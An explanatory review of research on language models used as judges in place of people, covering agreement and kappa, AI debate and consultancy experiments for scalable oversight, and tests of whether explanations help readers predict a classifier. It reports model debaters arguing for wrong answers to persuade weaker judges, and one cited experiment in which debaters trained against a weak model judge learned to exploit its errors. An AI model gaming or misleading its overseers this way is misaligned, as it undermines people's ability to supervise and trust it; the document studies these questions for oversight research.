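# When AI judges stand in for people: where their results diverge from human results

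## What an AI judge is and what it stands in for

Many evaluations of artificial intelligence are meant to find out how people will respond to what a system produces. For example, a hospital that uses software to write its discharge leaflets wants to know whether patients will understand them, and a company with a new chatbot wants to know which of two replies its customers would accept. Evaluators can test this directly by recruiting people to read the leaflets or compare the replies. Increasingly, they give these tasks to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) instead, and report the model's result as information about people.

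An AI judge is a language model that rates, chooses or answers where the evaluator wants the result to represent what people would have given. In the technical literature, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) usually covers only scoring and ranking. The wider definition used here also includes a model that takes a comprehension test in a patient's place. As with a model that grades such a test, the doubt is whether people would have given the same result.

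### Raters, stand-in readers and simulated people

A rater scores or labels a text as a human assessor would. If a school has a model mark essays against the teachers' rubric, the model is a rater, and its mark replaces the teacher's. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from software engineering, in which Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read software requirements and answered yes or no to whether each had a given quality. It agreed moderately with human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones.

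A stand-in reader is given some material and a task to do with it. The evaluator uses its success to estimate how much the material would help a person, so it replaces a measurement of what people can do after reading. *JRE-L* (2025), a system in which language models write popular science articles, includes a stand-in reader. A small model reads each draft and takes notes on the key terms, and fuller notes are treated as a sign that a general reader would find the draft clear. The designers chose a small model because they wanted its weaker comprehension to resemble that of a reader with little background.

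A simulated person is a language model instructed to answer or behave as a particular kind of human would. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a model answered questions about hospital discharge instructions as different groups of people would, including how hard the instructions were to understand. The model stands in for the whole range of answers people would give. For one long document, 30% of the human respondents chose one of the last two of five options, but the model never did; it overestimated how well people cope with long texts. *DischargeBench* (2026) writes the difficulty into the model's instructions, so its virtual patient with low health literacy misreads dosing intervals and nods along to hide confusion.

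A stand-in reader answers as well as it can, while a simulated person should make the mistakes the real person would make, so a perfect quiz score may mean that the simulation has failed. The same model can be used as a judge, a stand-in reader or a simulated person with one leaflet. As a judge, it rates the leaflet's clarity from 1 to 5. As a stand-in reader, it answers questions about the dosage. As a simulated person, it answers those questions as an anxious patient who left school at sixteen. There is no particular reason to expect the three results to match.

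### Why researchers use AI judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and participants drop out. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, recruited 397 people online, of whom 128 met the criteria and completed a long profile survey. Participants then read summaries and answered comprehension questions in three stages. Eighty-three finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the last.

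In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used AI stand-ins for human readers to compare ways of explaining a text classifier's decisions. They ran 24,560 experimental settings with one model for about $7. They say these stand-ins do not replace human studies, and they present the simulations partly as a reason to pay for human studies later. AI raters also save money, and Baltes and colleagues cite a labelling job that took OpenAI's GPT-4 two days and cost $122, while crowd workers took several weeks and cost $4,508.

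A model can also be asked to judge the same text again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarises earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time with the randomness in their output set to zero, and as little as 70% of the time at a higher setting. This repeatability lasts only while the same model is available, and companies update and withdraw models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares different judges on the same texts. On a benchmark of 419 paired answers, replacing the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the study with the next size up raised the share of correct verdicts from 46% to 62%.

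Researchers have since published guides to good practice. In guidelines last revised in June 2026, Baltes and 21 colleagues recommend checking a model's outputs against human judgment, and they see no compelling evidence that language models can accurately simulate human participants. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone setting up an AI judge, including who the audience is and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

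Researchers usually check an AI judge against a human subsample, the part of a dataset that people also judged. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), experts rate whatever sample is convenient, and researchers compute how often the model agrees, then discard the human ratings. The paper proposes keeping those ratings as the quantity of interest and treating the model's as cheap supplementary data.

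### Construct, validity and reliability

The construct is the quality an evaluator wants to measure, such as how understandable an explanation is to people. Nobody can observe it directly, so the evaluator has to argue that a score reflects it. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct rather than something else, such as the explanation's length or confident tone.

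Drawing on measurement theory, Chehbouni and colleagues stress that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted in a particular setting, not of the test itself. Good results on news summaries therefore don't establish that a judge is valid for medical ones. Correlation with human ratings is also only one kind of evidence for validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), for example, requires a verdict to stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being measured, and to change when a small edit does.

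Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A judge that always picked whichever of two answers came first would be perfectly reliable. Norman and colleagues found a weaker form of this bias in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 on a scale of self-consistency where 1 is perfect. Yet when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, Qwen picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%, compared with 50% for an even-handed judge.

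### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Researchers report it constantly, and it is easy to misread.

Suppose a person and an AI judge each go through 200 chatbot replies, and each calls 180 of them (90%) acceptable. If both had handed out their verdicts at random, they would still both say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both say "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the two judges cover. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$, an observed 85% works out as

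$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 what chance produces.

Agreement of 85% means 170 matching verdicts. With these totals, the person and the AI judge must have both accepted 165 replies and both rejected 5. The person rejected 20 replies, so the AI judge caught a quarter of them. A judge that accepted every reply without reading it would agree with the person more often, on 90% of the replies, but its kappa would be 0.

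In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians and an AI judge checked 234 answers from Google's Gemma 3 model for signs that someone had manipulated it. The judge agreed with each physician on about 82% of answers, but the kappas were only 0.36 and 0.26. The paper attributes the low kappas to the rarity of positive cases and concludes that the judge is a faithful stand-in. Rarity does lower kappa, but it doesn't fully explain these results, because the physicians reached a kappa of 0.78 with each other on the same answers. Working back from the kappas gives chance agreement of about 71% between the physicians and 71% to 76% between the judge and each physician, so rarity affected all the pairs about equally. The main difference is that the physicians disagreed with each other on about 6% of answers, while the judge disagreed with each of them on about 18%.

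Norman and colleagues report a similar drop on MT-Bench, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, where "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, because the 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge whose agreement with experts was 83% when it only had to match any one of them, and 51% when it had to match the majority.

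### Level, gain and ranking

Even an AI judge that tracks people fairly well may reproduce only part of the human results. Suppose a hospital tests three leaflets with a comprehension quiz, gives the same quiz to people who have read no leaflet, and then repeats both steps with three AI judges. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of correct answers.

| | People | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
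|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Leaflet A | 55 | 84 | 75 | 61 |
| Leaflet B | 65 | 88 | 85 | 60 |
| Leaflet C | 50 | 82 | 70 | 54 |

The level is the score itself, the gain is the improvement over the baseline (here, no leaflet), and the ranking is the order of the leaflets. Judge Y's levels are all 20 points too high, but its gains are exactly right. Judge X gets the ranking right but little else, and its gains are so small that the leaflets appear to barely help. Judge Z's levels are closest to the human levels, never more than 6 points off, but it ranks the wrong leaflet first.

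Judge X's small gains are partly a matter of room, since a reader who starts at 80 can improve by 20 points at most. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

They had language models predict other models' answers with and without an explanation. The plain gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11% to 36.5%. In the invented figures, leaflet B raises Judge X's score by 8 of a possible 20 points (40%) and people's scores by 25 of a possible 60 (42%). Whether these similar percentages make the judge a good match for people depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding if a leaflet is worth printing probably cares about the 25 points people gain.

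Researchers differ in which of these quantities they apply to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) approximates how useful explanations are to humans by measuring the gain in accuracy when a model is trained with them rather than without. Poché and colleagues rely on rankings because they consider raw scores comparable only when every other setting is the same.

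### The upper-bound assumption

The upper-bound assumption is that people would do no better than the AI judge with the same material. It can seem natural because language models read quickly and know a great deal. Under this assumption, a low score for the model means people would do badly too, because a person would not find an error that the model missed when using the same explanation. A high score leaves the human result open, since people might match it or do much worse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ordering but starts with the human. It has a model rate whether a human could follow another model's written reasoning, and treats what a human monitor could follow as a lower bound on what monitors in general could. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines a strict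 ceiling, the best performance that any agent could achieve with a given explanation, and keeps it separate from the explanation's effect on what people actually do. That ceiling is derived from decision theory, whereas the upper-bound assumption uses an actual model's score as the ceiling.

### When the model will do the job itself

Some AI judges do not stand in for anyone. A shop that uses a model to check every refund request wants correct decisions, so if the model catches frauds that the staff missed, its disagreement with them counts in its favour. The same applies to a model that will monitor another model's reasoning in daily use. Human performance may be a useful comparison in such cases, but matching it is not the goal.

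The two jobs can call for different judges, because a model can match people's preferences nearly as well as the best judge and still be poor at telling which answer is right. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used, records which answer is objectively correct. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.465 on MT-Bench, where the best judge reached 0.511, but only 0.283 on JudgeBench, where the best judge reached 0.875.

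A quiz result can be stronger evidence for some purposes than for others. If a model answers 88% of the questions about a leaflet, that is strong evidence of how well it would work in an app that reads leaflets for patients and answers their questions. It is evidence of how well a patient alone at home would understand the leaflet only to the extent that the model reads the way that patient does.

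## Debates judged by people and by language models

AI companies train their models partly on human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model knows far more chemistry than the person rating it, a wrong answer that sounds right may get the higher rating. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. Their premise was that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone might recognise it once each side has attacked the other's case.

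If people will judge debates, experiments on debate should test how people judge. Many have used language models as judges instead. A few have used both on the same or similar questions, and the results from human and model judges match on some points about debate and differ on others.

### How debate and consultancy work

A debate experiment starts with a question that has two possible answers, only one of them correct. The experimenters know which is correct and assign one answer to each of two copies of a strong language model, so one copy has to argue for the wrong answer. In the first round, each copy writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. In the second and third rounds, each reads the other's argument from the previous round and replies. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

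Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer that is correct in half of the sessions. The judge asks questions between rounds and picks an answer after the last one. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments often add a third condition, in which the judge answers with no help.

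The judge has to be weaker than the debaters, because a judge who knew the answer would score well however bad the debate was. Experimenters create this gap either by hiding information from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters can read, or by choosing a less capable model as the judge. They can then test how well a weaker judge supervises a stronger system on questions whose answers they can check.

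When a language model judges a debate in place of a person, its score is evidence about human supervisors only if the same arguments persuade both.

### The same gain, but a different lead over consultancy

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with both human and language-model judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked quotes that matched the text as verified. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultant. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, whom the researchers had trained and selected from a group of 30. They made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

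The percentages of correct answers were as follows, with GPT-4-Turbo as the model judge.

| | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| No help | 60 | 48 |

People and the model both did best with debate, followed by consultancy and then no help. Debate's gain over no help was 28 points for both people (88 − 60) and the model (76 − 48), but its lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for the model. A team that tested only the model would have ranked the conditions correctly but overestimated the advantage of a second debater, putting it at more than twice what it was for people.

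The equal 28-point gains for people and the model are less comparable than they look. The researchers measured people's unaided accuracy in a later experiment on 24 different questions, so the human gain depends on the two sets being equally hard. People also had less room to improve. They gained 28 of a possible 40 points (70%), and the model gained 28 of a possible 52 (54%). Debate's lead over consultancy with human judges doesn't depend on matching two sets of questions, because people judged both on the same 47 questions.

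Most of the difference between the judges comes from consultancy, which raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. The researchers suspect that model judges tend to go along with a consultant, because accuracy in consultancy rose when the judge had more rounds to ask questions. People also had trouble with consultants, though less often than the model. In consultancy, 74% of people's wrong choices happened because they failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer.

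Some evidence also suggests that people and models differ in what persuades them. The researchers gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based on how often it persuaded model judges. GPT-4-Turbo's rating was 141, Claude 2.1's was 79 and GPT-3.5's was −60. With human judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 produced very similar results, even though their ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

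Khan and colleagues took the hidden-story design from Michael and colleagues, who had tested it with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that work, debate helped the judges when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. The judges were human in both cases, so when two studies of debate disagree, the reason may be the debaters rather than the judges.

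### Nine tasks with no human judges

Kenton and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, used language models instead of people as judges. They describe the models as "stand-ins for human judges" and say they chose them to cut costs and work faster. This let them cover nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, which took about five million calls to language models. No study with human judges has covered nearly as wide a range. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the debating, and the judges ranged from the same model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B.

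Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but its advantage over no help was much less consistent. On the three tasks where only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the five text tasks where judges saw the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than when they answered without help.

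The researchers suspect that training has made models good at answering questions directly but has given them little practice at weighing two sides of an argument. If so, a finding that debate doesn't help may reflect how developers trained the judges, and debate might still help people. The researchers list studies with human judges as future work. One of the Google DeepMind researchers later told a reader that the team was using weak models as judges mainly because this let it iterate faster than it could with human judges. The researcher expected people to do the judging when developers align a model in practice, and would want significantly more validation before models took over that job.

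### Equally accurate judges with different mistakes

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used human judges with strong opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges decided whether claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread" were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

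Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The comparison somewhat favours debate, because the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. GPT-4o judged the debates correctly 69.8% of the time with no special instructions.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy was close to that of the human judges. The researchers also ran the model on every claim that a person had judged, and in debate the model and the person gave the same verdict on 67.9% of the claims.

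To see what that number means, suppose the two judges' mistakes had nothing to do with each other. With only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.701 \times 0.698 + 0.299 \times 0.302 \approx 0.58$$

Unrelated mistakes would therefore give about 58% agreement, and perfectly matching mistakes would give almost 100%. The observed agreement was 67.9%. With 448 sessions, the ten-point difference from 58% is too large to be noise, so the person and the model had a modest tendency to misjudge the same claims.

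The person was wrong in 29.9% of sessions and GPT-4o in 30.2%, and exactly one of them was wrong in 32.1%, so both were wrong in (29.9 + 30.2 − 32.1) / 2 = 14% of sessions. When a person misjudged a claim, then, the model got it right slightly more than half of the time. Someone who used GPT-4o to predict which claims would mislead people would miss about half of them, even though the overall error rates were nearly the same.

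Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation, since two people who are each right 70% of the time would also often disagree. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often their human judges agreed with one another on the same claim, so it's hard to say how much of the 32% comes from the judge being a machine.

In consultancy, the default GPT-4o agreed with people on only 52.2% of the claims, which isn't statistically different from 50%. People were right 60% of the time, so a second judge with unrelated mistakes and an accuracy between 50% and 75% would agree with them on 50% to 55% of the claims. GPT-4o therefore made mistakes partly similar to people's after a debate, but showed no sign of doing so after hearing a single consultant.

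The researchers also gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant and told it to judge as that person. Agreement in consultancy rose to 64.7%, possibly because a judge who hears only one side falls back on prior opinions, which the persona supplies. In debate, agreement fell from 67.9% to 66.1%, while accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

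Rahman and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that persona judges could supervise advanced AI, and they may well be right. But the personas fail as a simulation of people, because a model playing someone who is right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time. The persona judges were 78.5% accurate, so they would agree with people 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated to people's. Their actual agreement was only about 5 points above that baseline, compared with 10 for the default model. The sceptics' personas did worst, with agreement falling from 70.4% to 64.8%.

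### People who changed their minds

The choice of judge matters more now that model judges are used to train other models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's errors. The paper's own study is the most detailed comparison of human and model judges so far, with 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

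The researchers picked ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Each false statement fits a false general belief, in this case that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. No outside expert checked the statements, so the answer key may contain errors.

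The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a paid-research website. Participants first said which general belief they held, then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered a question to check that they had paid attention, and chose again. In the consultancy group, people questioned a single copy of the same model instead of reading a debate.

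Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. The gain is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests in the study (p = .028). In consultancy, 41 of 80 people were right before and 39 after, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than it did in debate.

The changes people made to their first answers are more informative than the totals. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer (35%), and only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it (11%). In consultancy, 41% of those who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 44% of those who started out right switched away from it. People in both groups changed their minds, but only debate made them more likely to switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

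Even so, 57.6% isn't a high score on a two-option question, and with 92 people it can't be distinguished from guessing. The evidence for debate is the improvement in scores. Debate's change was 19 points better than consultancy's, with a rough margin of error of 17 points either way.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers see signs that the correction carries over to related questions, but the result was not statistically significant.

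### What the models did with the same debates

The researchers ran the model judges in two ways. In the first, each model simply answered, read the debate and answered again. In the second, they instructed each model to hold a general belief, true in half of the runs and false in the rest, so that its starting accuracy would be close to people's. The percentages of correct answers before and after debate were as follows.

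| Model judge | No belief assigned | Belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Three of these ten changes are statistically significant, and all three are gains. GPT-5.2 improved with no assigned belief, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with an assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4's drop of about 6 points is not quite significant (p = .068). Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, lost accuracy with no assigned belief, and Gemma's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

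The open models lost accuracy because they strongly favoured whichever argument came first. The models saw every debate in both orders. With no belief assigned, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side opened and 42.4% when it came second. Its starting accuracy was 74.4%, so debate improved its accuracy in one order and greatly reduced it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

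Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model the researchers tested in consultancy, where its score fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Its scores after debate and after consultancy don't differ significantly. The paper's finding that debate has no advantage over consultancy for model judges therefore comes from one model.

### Could something else explain the difference?

Unlike the participants, the models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve and more correct answers to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 started with 162 right answers and 28 wrong ones, an accuracy of 85%. It abandoned 17 of the right ones, or 10.5%, the same rate as people in the main debate condition. If people had started with Claude's accuracy and switched answers at the rates they actually did, their accuracy would also have fallen, from 85% to about 81%. This calculation probably overstates the drop, because people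 who know an answer are probably harder to talk out of it than people who guessed. Even so, the difference in starting accuracy partly explains why Claude's score fell while the participants' score rose.

Claude corrected a smaller share of its mistakes than people did, 5 of 28 compared with 19 of 54. But GPT-5.2 made 37% of the improvement available to it and Gemini 3 Flash made 43%, compared with 28% for people. The models' high starting scores can explain why their gains look small, but not why some models gained and others didn't.

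Assigning beliefs to the models was meant to remove their head start, and it brought them down to about 50%. It also created a new difference. Before the debate, people's general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with assigned beliefs. People held their beliefs loosely, as expected on topics they had barely heard of. The models were told to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues accept that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting.

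The results for false beliefs suggest that models handled the conflict differently. People who began with the false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13% to 8%. A model that keeps arguing from a false belief after a good debate may be failing to respond to the evidence, or it may be following its instructions. Neither version of the experiment tests a model that, like the human participants, really didn't know the answer.

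The human samples are also small, and the gains varied between them. Two more groups in the study, of 127 and 105 people, judged debates in the same way as the main group before going on to a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 and just under 4 percentage points, compared with 16 in the main group. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people answered correctly before the debate and 190 did afterwards, a gain of about 10 points with a margin of roughly 5 either way.

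The evidence that people gain from debate is therefore stronger than it would be from the main condition alone, but the gain is probably smaller than the headline figure and is no longer clearly larger than the best models' gains. With an assigned belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from 50.3% and gained 9.8 points, which is almost exactly the pooled human result. The paper's title fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models but is too broad for the other models.

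Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn something the judge already believes. This explanation seems the most convincing because it also fits the earlier studies. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, neither the human judges nor the model judges could see the story, and both gained 28 points. Kenton and colleagues found reliable gains only where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read.

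### Votes, discussions and mixed panels

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. The majorities were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best human result in the study.

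Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs went from 50.5% to 53.8% accuracy by majority vote, which isn't a significant gain, and panels of seven did no better. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 62% of the time, but three judges who always make the same mistakes stay at 58%. The Claude panels were close to the second case. After the debate, the majority was right 95% of the time when two of the three copies had the true belief and 12% of the time when two had the false one. The researchers didn't test voting with a mixture of models, so the comparison is between a varied group of people and copies of a single model.

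When panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven Claude copies, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to switch sides as one in the majority. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but it made them more confident.

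In the mixed panels, one person discussed the debate with two models without being told that they were models. One model was assigned the true belief and the other the false one. The people went from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, and none of these changes was significant. In this one experiment, the two models together gained about 13 points from the debate, more than three times the people's gain, but lost most of it in the discussion.

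### Which conclusions survive a change of judge

The best-supported finding is that judges do better with two opposed advocates than with one. This held for the trained annotators in 2024, the COVID-19 sceptics and mainstream believers in 2025, and almost every model tested. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, on questions it could mostly answer correctly without help. The size of the advantage differs between models and people. In Khan and colleagues' study, it was more than twice as large for the model judge as for people, and the later studies do not suggest a correction that would work in general.

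Whether debate is better than no help depends on what the judge knows. When the debaters have a document that the judge can't see, people and reasonably capable models both benefit. Without such a document, a model's result is weak evidence about people, because the model brings its own knowledge of the subject. This is also why models scored below people on the hidden stories, level with them on COVID-19 and far above them on science and technology, so it is hard to treat a model's score as an upper limit on what people would score.

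The finding about confidence transfers least from human judges to model judges. After a debate, people who felt sure were usually right. Discarding every judgement with confidence below 75% left Khan and colleagues with about two thirds of the questions and 94% accuracy, and participants in Carro and colleagues' study showed the same pattern at a lower level. A supervisor could therefore use people's confidence to decide which answers to recheck. The same rule could backfire with model judges. In the mixed panels, models with a false assigned belief reported confidence above 84 out of 100 while answering correctly less than a third of the time.

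## Explanations tested on whether a reader can predict the model

An explanation of an AI model should tell the reader how the model behaves, including where it goes wrong, whereas a debate should lead its judge to the right answer. Researchers can test an explanation by asking readers to predict what the model will do with new inputs. If readers predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation is useful to them. This property is called simulatability, because the reader tries to simulate the model.

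Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model has an advantage over asking whether they like it, because an explanation that sounds convincing but is false about the model should not improve their predictions. But the result also depends on the reader, since someone who can already predict the model has little to gain.

### One trial with a simple classifier

Suppose a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) labels short biographies "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon". The reader first sees 20 biographies with the classifier's labels, then a new one without a label. It describes a woman who trained in oral surgery and repairs broken jaws and teeth. She is a surgeon, but the classifier labels her a dentist.

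Without an explanation, the reader will probably say "surgeon". The woman is a surgeon, but the prediction is wrong because the classifier said "dentist". In the second condition, the reader also learns that words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" push the classifier strongly towards "dentist". The reader sees that the biography mentions teeth and correctly predicts "dentist". The explanation's gain is the increase in readers' accuracy over many biographies when they have the explanation.

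The explanation has to describe the classifier in general or its decisions on the first 20 biographies, because explaining its decision on the new biography would reveal the answer.

### Why language models replaced human readers

Comparing many explanation methods this way takes a lot of readers. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues asked their AI stand-in for 20 predictions in each of 24,560 settings, or 491,200 in total, far more than any human study could collect. They add that small changes in presentation can easily distort human results.

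Their evidence that models could replace human participants came largely from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human study with seven language models as the participants. In the original study, an app decided whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe. Some participants read causal explanations of its decisions, and others read counterfactual ones, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's decisions on new cases and said how confident they felt. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely depended on the model and on whether it could see its own earlier answers.

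One repeated study is weak support for replacing human readers with AI judges in general. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that human readers would rank the explanation methods in the same order.

### The ConSim protocol

ConSim tests concept-based explanations, which break a classifier's internal activity into patterns called concepts and describe each one by the words that activate it most. A concept activated by "attorney", "lawyer" and "counsel" is easy to interpret, while one activated by "Paris", "MIT" and "Vincent" is not. The explanation lists the important concepts for each category and whether each counts for or against it.

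The stand-in reader first receives a description of the task and, in some conditions, the concepts for each category. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with the concepts behind each decision. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The researchers choose the 40 texts so that the classifier is right on half of them. To compare methods across different classifiers and datasets, they treat each setting as a vote on which method scored higher.

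With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the reader, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked highest. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below no explanation at all. Two of Google's Gemini models produced similar rankings. But when the category names were visible, GPT-4o mini predicted no better with explanations than without them. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself.

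### Small gains in the replication

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues followed up this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), a replication using six datasets of biographies, film reviews, news articles and short emotional messages. The stand-in readers were four fairly small models, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides concepts, they tested attributions, which show how much each word contributed to a decision, and rationales, which are written justifications.

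The broad ranking of concept methods held up, but the gains were small. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concepts generally improved predictions by one to three percentage points compared with the same prompt without them. Attributions helped only Qwen significantly, and rationales helped none of the three. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation, and significantly worse in four of five comparisons.

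In the condition with the least information, a reader saw only the task description and the category names, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's decisions. It still matched the classifier on more than 70% of the texts in several datasets.

That is higher than it sounds, because a reader who always gave the true label would score only 50%. Take 100 texts, of which the classifier labels 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly. A reader who matches it on 70 texts can have matched at most 50 of the correct decisions, so at least 20 of the matches must be errors. In general, if the reader matches a share $a$ of the classifier's correct decisions and a share $b$ of its errors,

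$$\text{score} = 0.5a + 0.5b$$

and a score of 0.7 requires $b$ to be at least 0.4, even when $a$ is 1. The reader therefore predicted 40% or more of the classifier's mistakes without knowing anything about the classifier.

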